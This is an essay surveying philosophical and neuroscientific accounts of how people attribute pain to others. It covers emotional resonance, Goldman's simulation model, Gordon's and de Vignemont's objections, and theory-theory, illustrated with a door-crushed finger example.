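# Attributing pain without emotional resonance: theory-based and hybrid accounts

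## Judging that someone is in pain, and feeling it with them

People judge that others are in pain every day, usually without noticing it. Philosophers of mind and cognitive neuroscientists study how they do this. According to some accounts, observers learn of another person's pain by producing something like it in themselves, while according to others they work it out from what they know about pain. The dispute is hard to follow, and the accounts are harder to test, without first separating several things that tend to happen together when someone gets hurt.

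Suppose a heavy door shuts on a woman's finger, and she gasps, grimaces and clutches her hand. A colleague standing next to her will almost certainly judge that she is in pain, which is attribution. He may also form some idea of how much it hurts, enough to decide whether she needs an ice pack or a hospital. He may wince and feel something unpleasant himself, possibly even in his own finger. This is resonance if his state resembles her pain or distress and was caused by seeing or thinking of her pain. He may also be upset in a way that doesn't resemble anything she feels, such as being queasy at the sight of blood or anxious because he let go of the door. And he may want her pain to stop, which is concern.

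Any of these can occur without some of the others. A torturer has to attribute pain to do his work, but he has no concern for his victim. People can also report the judgment and the feeling separately. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, showed 38 people photographs of limbs being injured and of faces in pain. They rated, from 1 to 9, how much pain the person in the photograph felt and how much pain they themselves felt while looking. For injuries, the averages were 6.73 for the other person and 6.14 for the self; for faces, they were 6.20 and 5.05.

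The self-ratings are surprisingly high, and they probably reflect general discomfort as much as pain. In an experiment by Jody Osborn and Stuart Derbyshire, only about 30 of 100 people who looked at pictures of injuries reported pain in the same place as the injury. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes the experiment on its website. Most people, then, do not feel pain in a particular part of the body when they see an injury.

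### Pain and suffering

IASP also maintains the standard definition of pain, which it revised in 2020. On this definition, pain is an unpleasant experience with both a sensory and an emotional side, which either accompanies harm (or the threat of harm) to the body's tissues or resembles an experience that does. Pain is therefore an experience rather than an injury. If an anaesthetic had numbed the colleague's finger, she would feel no pain when the door crushed it. An amputee can also feel pain in a hand that no longer exists.

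The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain* explains that pain experiences are private in a strong sense. Everyone in the corridor can see her finger, but only she can know of her pain by feeling it. This privacy is why attributing pain to others needs explaining. Resonance alone is also not enough, because the pang an observer feels is his own, and something further has to connect it to her.

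Pain has a sensory component, which covers where it is, how strong it is and what it is like (crushing, throbbing, burning), and an affective component, which is its unpleasantness. In *The Anatomy of Suffering*, Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016) count ten ingredients in the pain of someone who hits her own hand with a hammer, including location, intensity, general discomfort, arousal, the pull on attention, the urge to rub the hand and the lesson about using hammers. They sort the ten into sensory, affective and cognitive groups. Hypnosis, changes of mood and opioid drugs can alter the affective side more than the sensory side, or the reverse, so the distinction between them is real. Most of the ingredients also occur without pain, as arousal does in anger. An observer might therefore share some of them and not others, so we need to ask how much of her pain he feels and which parts.

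There is disagreement about how far the components of pain can separate. The philosopher Nikola Grahek took pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, to be the only pure case of pain without unpleasantness. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* recounts that these patients can say where and when it hurts but show no distress. *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (2023) rejects Grahek's reading. Asymbolics smile or laugh at stimuli severe enough to draw blood, so it is at least fair to ask whether they are in pain.

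Suffering is a wider notion than pain. *Defining suffering in pain* (Noe-Steinmüller, Scherbakov and colleagues, 2024) reviews 111 articles and defines pain-related suffering as a severely negative experience in response to a perceived threat to one's integrity as a self and one's identity as a person. Its framework has eight dimensions, including social, existential and spiritual ones. Grief can cause suffering without bodily pain, and pain does not always cause suffering. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* cites a study of emergency patients in which nearly a fifth of those who reported a high level of pain said that they were not suffering. The colleague with the bruised finger is probably also in pain without suffering. Judging that she is in pain is a narrower task than judging that she suffers, and an observer could get one right and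 the other wrong.

### Contagious pain and empathetic pain

The philosopher Pierre Jacob distinguishes two kinds of vicarious pain. One kind, contagious pain, is self-centred. The observer's body prepares for an injury of its own, much as a person in a panicking crowd catches fear without thinking about anyone else's. Jacob (2015), in *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences*, illustrates this with an experiment by Avenanti and colleagues. Participants watched a needle go deep into a right hand, and the motor pathway to the matching muscle in their own right hand became less excitable, although nobody had told them whose hand they were watching. Jacob thinks the participants were imagining that they were about to feel pain at the same spot on their own bodies.

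Empathetic pain is directed at the other person. Jacob sets five conditions on it, which in the case of the door come to this:

- The observer's state resembles the colleague's pain to some extent (interpersonal similarity).
- Her pain causes his state, and not the other way round (causation).
- He shares the unpleasantness of her pain, its affective side (affectivity).
- He ascribes pain to her (ascription).
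- He cares about her (care).

Contagious pain can meet the first two conditions but not the ascription condition, because the man would flinch and guard his own finger without forming any belief about hers. Both kinds are resonance, since both involve a state that resembles her pain and was caused by it. They differ in whether the observer ascribes pain to her.

Jacob's ascription condition makes attribution part of empathetic pain, so by definition everyone who has empathetic pain also attributes pain. He still has to explain how feeling bad leads someone to believe that another person hurts, which he calls a puzzle. He tentatively suggests that empathetic pain is mostly unpleasantness with no bodily location. The unpleasantness makes the observer expect a bodily sensation, and when none comes, the observer resolves the mismatch by taking the other person's pain to be the cause of his own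 disturbed state. But to do that, the observer seems already to need the thought that she is in pain, which the account was meant to explain. Jacob also allows that someone can judge from expressive behaviour that another person is in pain without sharing any feeling.

The care condition is contentious for a different reason: many neuroscientists leave care out of empathy. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, uses a four-part definition of empathy: the observer is in an affective state, the state is similar to the other person's, observing or imagining the other's state elicited it, and the observer knows that the other is its source. Without the fourth part, the state is contagion. Singer treats wanting to relieve the other's pain as part of compassion, which is feeling *for* someone rather than *with* them and is close to what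 concern means here. When empathy is so strong that the line between self and other blurs, it becomes distress, which tends to make people withdraw.

Some of this disagreement is only about the word "empathy", which some authors use for several of these phenomena at once, as *What is Sympathy?* notes. But the same sight can affect concern and personal distress differently. *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain* describes an experiment by Lamm and colleagues in which participants watched faces in pain. Those who concentrated on the other person's feelings reported more concern, and those who imagined themselves in that person's place reported more distress. A result about "empathy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these responses the experimenters measured.

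### What an observer has to go on

The man in the corridor has up to three kinds of evidence that his colleague is in pain. He can see and hear her express it through her face, her gasp and the way she holds her hand. He can see the cause, a heavy door shutting on her finger. She can also tell him that it hurts. Many experiments supply only one of the three, or replace speech with a simple signal. In a well-known study by Singer and colleagues, participants learned from an arrow that their partner was receiving a painful stimulus.

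Each kind of evidence can mislead. People fake or suppress expressions, a crushed finger may be numb, and reports can be false. Reports still have a special standing because only the speaker feels the pain, and the notes to IASP's definition of pain state that others should respect such reports. The notes also state that speech is only one of several ways to express pain, and that a human or animal unable to communicate may still be in pain.

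The kinds of evidence also seem to call on different abilities. An expression could set off a matching response in someone who knows nothing about what happened. An observer learns little from seeing the door unless he knows, or can imagine, what doors do to fingers, and to understand a report he must know what the word "pain" means. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, found a similar division in the brain imaging literature. Bodily cues such as facial expressions tend to engage regions involved in sharing experiences, while information about a person's circumstances tends to engage a largely separate set involved in reasoning about minds. The two kinds of cue can conflict, as when an observer sees a person crying but knows that she has just won an Olympic gold medal, and the observer may then rely on either one. So a person who is bad at reading expressions might still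 be good at inferring pain from circumstances, and a test that uses only one kind of cue cannot settle whether that person can attribute pain.

### What brain imaging measures

Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a region become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby blood vessels normally deliver more blood than the extra activity requires. As *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* explains, the resulting signal peaks some four to five seconds after the event that triggered it, and researchers usually record it in blocks of tissue several millimetres across, called voxels. A single voxel holds a great many neurons, which may be doing different things. Researchers then compare the signal between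 conditions, such as when a participant looks at a crushed finger and when he looks at an unharmed one. They call a region "activated" if its signal differs between the two.

The link between blood flow and neural activity is looser than researchers long assumed. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use directly alongside the usual BOLD signal in 40 people doing mental arithmetic and memory tasks. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that Singer links to reasoning about other minds. The finding therefore casts most doubt on imaging claims about inference, but claims about resonance rely on the same signal.

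Studies of observed pain often find activity in the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex. The anterior insula is the front part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The midcingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and some papers call the relevant part of it the anterior cingulate. Both regions are also active when people are in pain themselves. In *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, Timmers, Park and colleagues (2018) pooled 128 imaging studies of empathy and found activity in both regions whether participants saw faces in pain or injuries being inflicted. Injuries also activated frontal and parietal areas that faces did not, but some of that difference may arise because there were 48 comparisons for injuries and only 22 for faces. Zaki and Wager's group point out that both regions also respond to arousal and attention, so activity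 there does not by itself show that an observer feels anything like pain.

### Is resonance necessary?

The central question is whether emotional resonance is necessary for attributing pain, merely helpful, or a by-product of attributing it. If resonance is necessary, people without it should be unable to attribute pain. If it only helps, they should still attribute pain, but more slowly or less accurately, perhaps only with some kinds of evidence. If it is a by-product, they should judge pain as well as anyone else.

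"Necessary" can also mean two things. An observer might need to resonate on each occasion, or he might only need to have felt pain at some time to learn what it is, and could then infer it in others. According to IASP's notes, people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences, which fits the second reading but doesn't address the first.

Correlations in ordinary observers do not show whether people use their own distress to judge someone else's pain. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, physicians watched videos of people in pain, and their estimates of the pain rose with the distress the videos caused them (a correlation of 0.62). Their distress may have informed their estimates, but it is just as possible that judging the pain to be severe distressed them, or that the more graphic videos raised both. Singer reports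 that people who empathize strongly are not reliably better at working out what others think. This suggests that the two abilities are separate, but reasoning about minds in general is not the same skill as judging pain. Better evidence has to come from people in whom emotional resonance is absent or reduced, and from cases where observers would misjudge the pain if they relied on their own reaction.

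The rival accounts are theories of mindreading, which here means representing other people's mental states by any process. Simulation accounts hold that an observer represents another person's pain by producing a similar state in himself, reusing the mechanism that produces such states when he is hurt himself. Theory-theory holds that he infers the pain from a largely tacit body of knowledge about what causes pain and what pain causes people to do. Hybrid accounts hold that mindreading involves both processes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes an emerging consensus that it does.

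## Simulation accounts: automatic mirroring and deliberate imagining

Simulation accounts start from the fact that an observer's mind is much like the one he is trying to understand. He can apply his own mind to the other person's situation and note the result, so he needs few general beliefs about how minds work. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare this to predicting how an aeroplane will fly by testing a model of it, whereas a theory-theorist would calculate the answer from aerodynamics. The observer doesn't have to build a model, because his own mind serves as one. Hume and Adam Smith had versions of the idea. Its modern form dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper defending it against theory-theory. Alvin Goldman worked it out in detail in *Simulating Minds* (2006).

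The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, substantially revised 2017) separates simulationists' claim that people simulate other people's mental states at all from their claim that simulation plays a central role in mindreading. People could simulate constantly without relying on simulation to learn what others feel. The man who saw the door shut on the woman's finger, for example, might produce a pain-like state in himself every time he sees an injury and still find out about her pain in some other way.

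It is unclear how central a role simulation has to play in mindreading. Goldman says that people often mindread by simulating but declines to say how often. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft suggest judging how important a faculty is for a task by what happens to people who lack or have lost it. This test is more useful because researchers can look for such people, but simulationists have not said how badly mindreading would have to suffer for simulation to count as central. Not all simulationists claim that every case of mindreading involves simulation. Anyone who knows that a boy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can conclude without simulating anything that he is happy.

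### What makes one state a simulation of another

On the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in some significant respect, such as its content, its typical causes and effects, the way it feels or the brain activity underlying it. This definition correctly counts the man's twinge as a simulation of the woman's pain, because the two states resemble each other. But since resemblance runs in both directions, it also counts her pain as a simulation of his twinge, which is absurd.

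Goldman's solution adds the condition that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions by resembling the other state. A mental image of a banana plausibly has the function of resembling the sight of a banana, but the sight of a banana does not have the function of resembling anyone's mental image. Nor does the woman's pain have the function of resembling what bystanders feel.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Goldman's definition still counts some theorizing as simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with three people. Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. A second person, who can't see one, pictures a yellow banana using his visual system. Rosanna, a "super-reasoner", constructs an image of a yellow banana from her detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her visual system. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and fulfills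 its function by doing so, so it is a simulation under Goldman's definition. Yet she arrived at it in the way theory-theory describes. A definition that covers both Rosanna and someone who simply pictures a banana doesn't capture what simulationists and theory-theorists disagree about.

There could also be a super-reasoner about pain. She would know everything about nerves and injuries, and would derive from that knowledge a state resembling the pain of a crushed finger, without activating her own pain system. No human could do this, but the case shows that even a perfect match between an observer's state and the other person's pain would not show how the observer's state came about.

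Hurley therefore defined simulation as the reuse of a mechanism, meaning a physical structure, such as a part of the brain, that carries out a mental process. People use a mechanism when it does its primary job and reuse it when they activate it for a different one. For example, seeing uses the visual system and picturing reuses it. This definition excludes Rosanna's case but, as Goldman pointed out, it includes too much. If somebody pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, he is reusing the same kind of mechanism that she is using, but nobody would say that he is simulating what she sees.

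Many simulationists, probably including Goldman in his later work, have ended up requiring both. On the combined definition, an observer's state simulates another person's state if:

- both are mental states;
- the observer's state resembles the other person's in some significant respects;
- the other person's state came from using a certain kind of mechanism;
- the observer's state came from reusing a mechanism of that same kind.

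Under the combined definition, if Napoleon pictured a red apple in 1815, he simulated the experience of everyone who has ever seen a red apple or ever will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely accepts this odd consequence, since images of red apples in general do seem to simulate sightings of red apples in general. For pain, the definition implies that simulation and resonance can each occur without the other. The super-reasoner would have resonance without simulation. A novelist who imagines a burn while nobody is burning simulates the pain of burns but doesn't resonate with anyone, because resonance has to come from perceiving or thinking of somebody's pain.

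In *Simulation Theory*, Spaulding argues that simulationists should count only close, detailed copying as simulation, because resemblance is too loose a standard. A pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 resembles a person doing the sum only in the abstract, since it reaches the same result by different workings. Theorizing often resembles another person's thinking in the same way, so resemblance alone wouldn't distinguish it from simulation. A functioning model rocket meets the stricter standard because it copies the parts of a real rocket and the relations between them.

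Even a close match might be accidental, as William Ramsey's example shows. A baseball fan sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base and expects the pitcher to throw there. Her perception and reasoning go through much the same steps as the pitcher's, but she is using her mind in the normal way, to find out facts about the game, rather than simulating him. Spaulding therefore adds three conditions. The success of the process must depend on the match. The process must run "off-line", cut off from its usual effects on action. And its inputs and outputs must stand in for the other person's states.

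The baseball case gives a reason to doubt that contagious pain is simulated, although it looks at first like the clearest example of simulated pain. Contagious pain readies the observer's body for injury, which is plausibly part of the pain system's primary job. If so, a man who sees a door crush someone's finger and pulls back his own hand is using his pain system, much as the fan is using her eyes. The process isn't fully off-line either, because he moves, and its output concerns his own finger and doesn't stand in for anything of the victim's. Jacob nevertheless treats contagious pain as a product of imagination, and so as simulated. Whether that is right depends on the pain system's primary job. Simulationists argue that the disgust mechanism first produced reactions to spoiled food and germs, and that evolution later co-opted it for noticing others' disgust, which would help animals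 learn what not to eat. A similar account of pain would have to explain why flinching at someone else's injury is a new use of the system rather than a false alarm in its original use.

### Goldman's three stages

Goldman's model describes how simulation leads an observer to judge that another person is in pain. As Saxe (2009), a critic, summarizes it in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, the observer generates a state that at least partly matches the other person's, categorizes it, and on that basis attributes a similar state to her. In the door case, the stages would go as follows.

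1. *Simulation.* The man sees the door close on the woman's finger and hears her gasp. His own pain system produces a state that resembles her pain, either automatically or because he pictures the door closing on him.
2. *Introspection.* He notices this state and classifies it as pain. Goldman takes introspection to be something like an inner sense: a process that takes the neural properties of the state as its input and delivers a category, here "pain", without any inference.
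3. *Attribution.* He judges that she is in pain.

Each stage causes the next. Goldman counts only the last stage as mindreading, and the other two contribute to it. If the process stopped after the simulation, the man would feel an unpleasant twinge but form no belief about the woman.

On this model, the observer needs the concept of pain by the second stage. He also has to keep his own condition out of the attribution, since a headache he already had is just as available to introspection as the simulated pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on simulation accounts, people attribute their own states to others by default and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting takes effort because they have to hold back their own preferences and reactions. Simulationists therefore predict egocentric errors, in which an observer attributes the state he would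 have been in himself.

Simulation is harder when the observer starts from behaviour. Spaulding distinguishes working backwards, from what someone did to the mental states that could have caused it, from working forwards, from those states to what the person will do next. If the man had missed the accident and seen only a woman bent over with her face screwed up, he would have to work backwards. He could try out states that would make him look like that, but pain, nausea and grief all would, and simulation alone gives him no way to choose between them or to know when to stop trying others. Most simulationists now accept that stored knowledge has to help here, which their opponents take as a sign that simulation is really a form of theorizing. The problem is smaller when the man has seen the door close, because he can work forwards from the cause.

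Gordon thinks that Goldman's introspective stage is unnecessary. His alternative builds on a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans about how people know their own beliefs. Someone who wonders whether he believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield thinks about the two cities rather than looking inward. According to Gordon, an observer who is simulating someone else can do the same within the simulation, and find out what the other person believes by considering how the world looks from that person's position. This works well for beliefs, but it is hard to see how it would work for pain, because no outward question settles whether a finger hurts. Even a crushed finger can be numb. So a simulationist about pain who wants the process to end in a judgment probably needs something like Goldman's second stage.

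### Whether simulating pain already amounts to representing it

Gordon disagrees more radically with Goldman, and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese agrees with him. In Goldman's model, simulation causes mindreading. Gordon and Gallese hold that simulating someone's state is often all there is to representing it, with no further judgment required. For Gallese, if Lisa sees John's disgusted face and mirrors his disgust, her disgust already represents his. The man's twinge would represent the woman's pain in the same way.

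Gordon's version relies more on imagination than on mirroring. He thinks Goldman wrongly assumes that an observer can only imagine *himself* in the other person's situation. The observer can also imagine being the other person, Mr Tees in Gordon's example, as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to Mr Tees in the imagining. Any state simulated there is already Mr Tees's, so the observer does not need to classify it and then attribute it to someone else. If Gordon is right, people can often understand one another without introspecting or applying concepts such as "pain" or "belief".

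Heal, Goldman and Jacob all argue that simulating a mental state cannot itself be mindreading, although it may lead to it. To mindread, they say, is to represent someone as being in a particular mental state, which requires having the concept of that state and judging that the person is in it. Undergoing a simulated state is a different event from making that judgment. The argument is valid, but Gordon and Gallese deny the premise that representing a mental state requires a judgment. They think most mindreading is more basic and involves no concepts.

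This is partly a dispute about how to use the word "mindreading". Attribution is a judgment by definition, so an observer who attributes pain has done more than simulate it. But there is also a substantive question of whether an observer can learn anything about someone else merely by sharing their state. De Vignemont and Jacob (2012), in *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, describe a woman who catches another person's anxiety. She feels anxious and doesn't know why. Then a third party tells her that the other person is anxious. She now shares his anxiety and knows about it, but her knowledge did not come from her feeling. Before she was told, she had the kind of state that Gallese takes to represent the other person's anxiety, and it gave her no indication that anyone else was anxious.

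The example is a weaker objection to Gordon's account, because the woman never imagined being the other person. But his account has a different problem. To imagine being Mr Tees, the observer has to pick out Mr Tees and put himself in Mr Tees's position, and when he stops imagining, he has to remember whose state it was. These tasks seem to be much of what Goldman assigns to the attribution stage.

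### Low-level and high-level mindreading

Goldman divides simulation-based mindreading into two levels. Low-level mindreading is simple, automatic and mostly unconscious, and it works by mirroring. A mirror mechanism becomes active both when a person undergoes a mental event and when he perceives a sign of the same type of event in someone else. The idea came from research in Parma, where Giacomo Rizzolatti's team found neurons in macaque monkeys that fire both when a monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else do so. If people have a mirror mechanism for pain, the woman's gasp could activate it in the man before he has thought about what happened.

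Goldman defines high-level mindreading as having at least one of three features: it is about relatively complex states such as beliefs, the observer can control part of the process, or the observer has some conscious access to it. It depends on what Goldman calls enactment imagination, the ability to create a rough copy of a mental state in oneself. The man would be using it if he deliberately pictured the door closing on his own finger and let himself react. There is decent evidence that visual imagining of this kind reuses the mechanisms of sight. Patients with left neglect, who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them, also leave out the left half of imagined scenes. People's eyes also move in roughly the same way when they visualize something as when they see it. The evidence for pain is thinner. De Vignemont and Jacob cite two studies in which imagining being in pain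 produced brain activity similar to that of real pain.

In 2008 Goldman condensed his position into four theses:

- Mirroring alone does not constitute mindreading.
- Some mindreading, the low-level kind, rests on mirroring.
- Other mindreading, the high-level kind, does not.
- Simulation-based mindreading includes the kind that rests on mirroring, but is broader.

Goldman counts pain among the states that people attribute partly by mirroring. He argues that the brain areas involved in mirroring are largely different from those at work in other mindreading, and that mirroring covers only a narrow range of states, so nobody can learn what someone believes by mirroring him. He also thinks that mirroring goes wrong less often than imagining. When a man mirrors a woman's pain, her state produces his fairly directly. When he imagines it, he has to choose what to feed into the simulation, and he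 may forget something relevant or include something about himself that he should have left out.

De Vignemont (2009), in *Drawing the boundary between low-level and high-level mindreading*, is sympathetic to Goldman but doubts that these are two distinct processes. None of the features that are supposed to separate them does so reliably. Some people consciously feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else being touched, although mirroring is supposed to be largely unconscious. Goldman himself says that much high-level mindreading is unconscious too. Imagining a movement engages the same brain circuits as watching someone else make it, even though imagining it is conscious and voluntary and so should be high-level. The type of state doesn't separate the levels either, at least for emotions. An observer can come to share a friend's happiness by seeing her face or by imagining her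 good news as his own.

Automaticity seems the most promising mark of mirroring. Psychologists call a process automatic if people can't control it and nothing interferes with it. For example, readers can't help reading a word even when their task is to name the colour of the ink. De Vignemont argues that mirroring pain is not automatic in this sense. Brain-imaging studies have found that the response varies with whether the observer thinks the pain is part of a useful treatment and, in men, with whether the sufferer has treated the observer unfairly. Goldman could answer that mirroring starts automatically and the observer then suppresses it, which de Vignemont calls the late appraisal model. In the rival early appraisal model, the observer evaluates the situation first, and the result determines whether he mirrors the pain at all. She thinks we can't tell from the existing studies which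 model is correct. If early appraisal is correct, even the simplest empathy for pain depends on knowledge of the context, and Goldman is wrong to call it "unmediated resonance".

Deliberate imagining is also only partly voluntary. De Vignemont points out that people can decide to imagine themselves in someone's place but can't decide to share that person's feeling as a result. Sharing the feeling is involuntary, as it is in mirroring.

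De Vignemont also disputes that mirroring is nearly free of error. Someone with chronic back pain might feel a pang when he watches someone else lift a heavy box, and wrongly conclude that the lifting hurts. Goldman agrees that this is an egocentric error but questions whether it involves mirroring. The person lifting the box shows no sign of pain, so the observer's pang may well come from imagination or inference. This reply is fair, but it implies that an automatic pang need not be mirroring, and Goldman concedes that the case poses a problem for his definition. De Vignemont concludes that mindreading forms a continuum and can be more or less automatic, conscious, informative and reliable.

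Her objections rule out a sharp boundary, but the two ends of the continuum still differ. Wincing at a gasp is quite different from deliberately working out how much a colleague's burn must hurt by remembering one's own. Goldman's fourth thesis, that people can simulate without mirroring, matters more for testing the rival accounts of pain attribution than where the boundary lies.

### What missing mirroring would show

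Someone who doesn't mirror another person's pain may still simulate it by deliberately imagining it. So judging pain correctly without mirroring it doesn't show that the person relied on theorizing.

De Vignemont discusses a case where the difference matters. A brain-imaging study by Cheng and colleagues found no activity in the pain network of medical practitioners who were watching painful events. De Vignemont takes them to have no pain mirroring, and yet, as she says, they believe that their patients are in pain. She concludes that high-level mindreading can take over from low-level mindreading when the two conflict, as the practitioners' brains did show activity in regions that Goldman links to high-level mindreading. But those regions are also the ones a theory-theorist would expect to be active when people reason about minds. The study leaves several explanations standing:

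- The practitioners imagined what the procedure would feel like and based their judgment on that.
- They knew that needles hurt and inferred the pain, without simulating anything.
- They mirrored the pain briefly, judged the patient to be in pain and then suppressed the response, as the late appraisal model allows.

The premise is also less certain than it sounds. In their later paper, de Vignemont and Jacob describe the same study as showing reduced activity in the affective part of the pain network, and reduced mirroring might be enough for attributing pain.

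Theory-theorists therefore need better cases than this one. One would be a person who cannot imagine pain either, for instance because he has no memories of pain to draw on. Another would be an observer who judges someone's pain correctly even though imagining himself in that person's place gives the wrong answer. Even then, a simulationist could say that the observer adjusted his simulation before running it, so it would matter how he got the information he used to adjust it.

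Simulationists face the same problem in reverse, because an observer who mirrors someone's pain and judges it correctly may still have inferred it, with the mirroring as a side effect.

### Imagining pain without feeling anything unpleasant

If calm observers judge pain by imagining it, they must be able to imagine pain without feeling bad, or at least without feeling very bad. Whether they can depends on what imagining involves. De Vignemont and Jacob adopt Goldman's distinction between supposing and enacting. The man in the corridor can suppose that the woman is in pain and work out what follows, for example that she will want ice and won't be typing this afternoon. He can do this without any discomfort, but he isn't simulating pain, because supposing requires no pain-like state. Goldman thinks that to suppose something is to enact believing it, but even on that view the man would be simulating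 a belief about pain, not pain itself.

Enacting being in pain means running one's own pain system off-line, with memories as input instead of signals from an injury. De Vignemont and Jacob hold that people can do this with either the sensory or the affective component of pain. They imagine a baby getting an injection in the shoulder while his mother holds him and his six-year-old sister watches. The sister tenses up as if the needle were about to enter her own shoulder, so she is mainly imagining the sensory component. The mother is pained by her son's distress but doesn't feel it in any particular part of her body, so she is imagining the affective component. If the components do separate like this, someone could in principle imagine where a pain is and how strong it is without imagining its unpleasantness. In practice the two probably tend to occur together. De Vignemont and Jacob think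 that the sister also anticipates the unpleasantness, because she is expecting an injection. Michael and Fardo argue in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?* that the available data fit alternatives to this model equally well.

Imagining only the sensory component would count as simulation under the combined definition, since it reuses part of the pain system and resembles the other person's pain in location and intensity. But it may not help anyone attribute pain. At Goldman's second stage, the observer has to classify his own state by introspection, and he may not classify a throbbing in the finger as pain if it isn't at all unpleasant. After all, some philosophers deny that people with pain asymbolia, whose sensations seem to be like this, are in pain at all.

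An observer who imagines only the unpleasantness has the opposite difficulty, because many states besides pain are unpleasant. De Vignemont and Jacob answer that empathetic pain, like hunger and thirst, is a bodily feeling without a location, and that this distinguishes it from purely psychological distress, such as distress at being left out of a game. The distinction makes sense, but it isn't clear that an observer could draw it by introspection alone. He may need to look at the crushed finger to know that his feeling has to do with pain, and in that case he is already relying on knowledge at the stage that Goldman keeps free of inference.

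A more ordinary way to imagine an injury calmly is to picture it and feel nothing. Suppose the man visualizes the door closing on his own finger and concludes that it would hurt. Visualizing reuses the visual system, so he has simulated *seeing* an accident. But if his pain system was inactive, he has not simulated pain, and he most likely inferred it from his knowledge that crushed fingers hurt. An observer can thus vividly imagine himself in someone's place and still reach his judgment by theorizing. People's reports that they imagined themselves in the sufferer's position therefore don't settle which process they relied on.

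On Goldman's account, a person who reports no discomfort may still have simulated another's pain without noticing, because enactment imagination can be unconscious and automatic. Spaulding defends unconscious imagining on the ground that several philosophers of imagination have argued for it independently. Unconscious simulation helps simulationists explain how calm observers judge pain, but it also means they can no longer treat observers' reports of their feelings as a test of whether simulation took place. They have to show instead that people judge pain less well when something disables the mechanisms needed to simulate it.

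## Theory-theory: inferring pain from what one knows about it

Theory-theorists expect that someone who could no longer simulate pain would still judge it well if he kept his knowledge of pain. On their view, the man in the corridor infers his colleague's pain much as a doctor infers an infection. *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) traces the name "theory-theory" to the philosopher Adam Morton, who introduced it in 1980 to stress that the claim that people use a theory of mind is itself a theory, and not obviously true.

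In *Understanding Other Conscious Minds*, Alonso (2019) describes theorizing as a process in which an observer combines information about someone with a stored body of information about minds to attribute a mental state to her. The observer may then predict what she will do. For example, a man sees a door shut on a woman's hand and hears her gasp. He knows that crushing injuries hurt and that pain makes people gasp, so he concludes that she is in pain and expects her to look for ice.

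Most theory-theorists write about beliefs and desires, but a folk theory that covers pain also needs laws specific to pain. A typical law about beliefs and desires is that someone who wants something, and believes that a certain action will get it, will decide to take that action if nothing interferes.

### What a folk theory of pain would contain

Written out, the part of the theory that the man needs might look like this:

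- Injury causes pain, usually at the injured spot, and worse injuries usually hurt more.
- Pain makes people wince, gasp, cry out or hold the part that hurts.
- People in pain want it to stop, so they pull away from whatever is causing it and avoid it afterwards.
- People in pain complain about it if they can speak and someone is there to listen.

All of these usually hold, but a competent observer also knows some of the exceptions. An anaesthetic prevents an injury from causing pain. A stoic person can be in agony with a calm face. Someone who is pretending can show and report pain without feeling it.

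Churchland (1999), in *Matter and Consciousness*, gives the general form of such laws: if a creature behaves in a certain way, then it is usually in a certain mental state. He compares them to the rule that a sound like thunder usually means lightning. However, anyone can check the thunder rule by looking for lightning, whereas an observer can check the link between wincing and pain only in his own case.

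The exceptions separate theory-theory from logical behaviourism, an older view that talk about pain is just talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, argued that even weakened versions of behaviourism are mistaken. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of it. Theory-theorists can easily explain this case because, on their view, pain is a hidden cause that usually produces effects such as wincing, and training can block those effects without removing the pain.

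Some theory-theorists also hold that the laws give the word "pain" its meaning. David Lewis proposed that everyday platitudes about mental states jointly define them, so that pain is whatever state plays the role the platitudes describe. This contrasts with the view, which Churchland observes is tempting, that words like "pain" and "itch" get their meaning from direct association with a quality, as people commonly suppose "red" does. Lewis's proposal would help with a problem that Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. People ascribe pain to others on the basis of what they observe and to themselves without observing anything, yet "in pain" means the same in both cases, as it would if a single role defined pain for everyone.

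It is less clear which platitudes people accept. Philosophers usually take pain to be an experience. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* describes experiments by Sytsma, Reuter and others which suggest that ordinary people think of it as a condition of the body, and further studies with more complicated results. Observers who hold these different conceptions can make different attributions from the same evidence. If a person with a crushed finger is distracted, an observer with the bodily conception might say that she still has a pain she isn't noticing, while one who thinks of pain as an experience would say that she has none at the moment.

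Observers do seem to apply the exception about stoicism. *Cognitive control* reports an experiment in which participants watched videos of an actress who either showed her pain openly or suppressed it. They rated her pain higher when she showed it openly. But when the researchers told them beforehand that she was suppressing her pain, they overestimated it whichever video they saw. Someone reasoning from a theory would do this, since suppression is evidence that she feels more pain than her face shows. A simulationist could reply that the participants imagined how much pain they would have been hiding.

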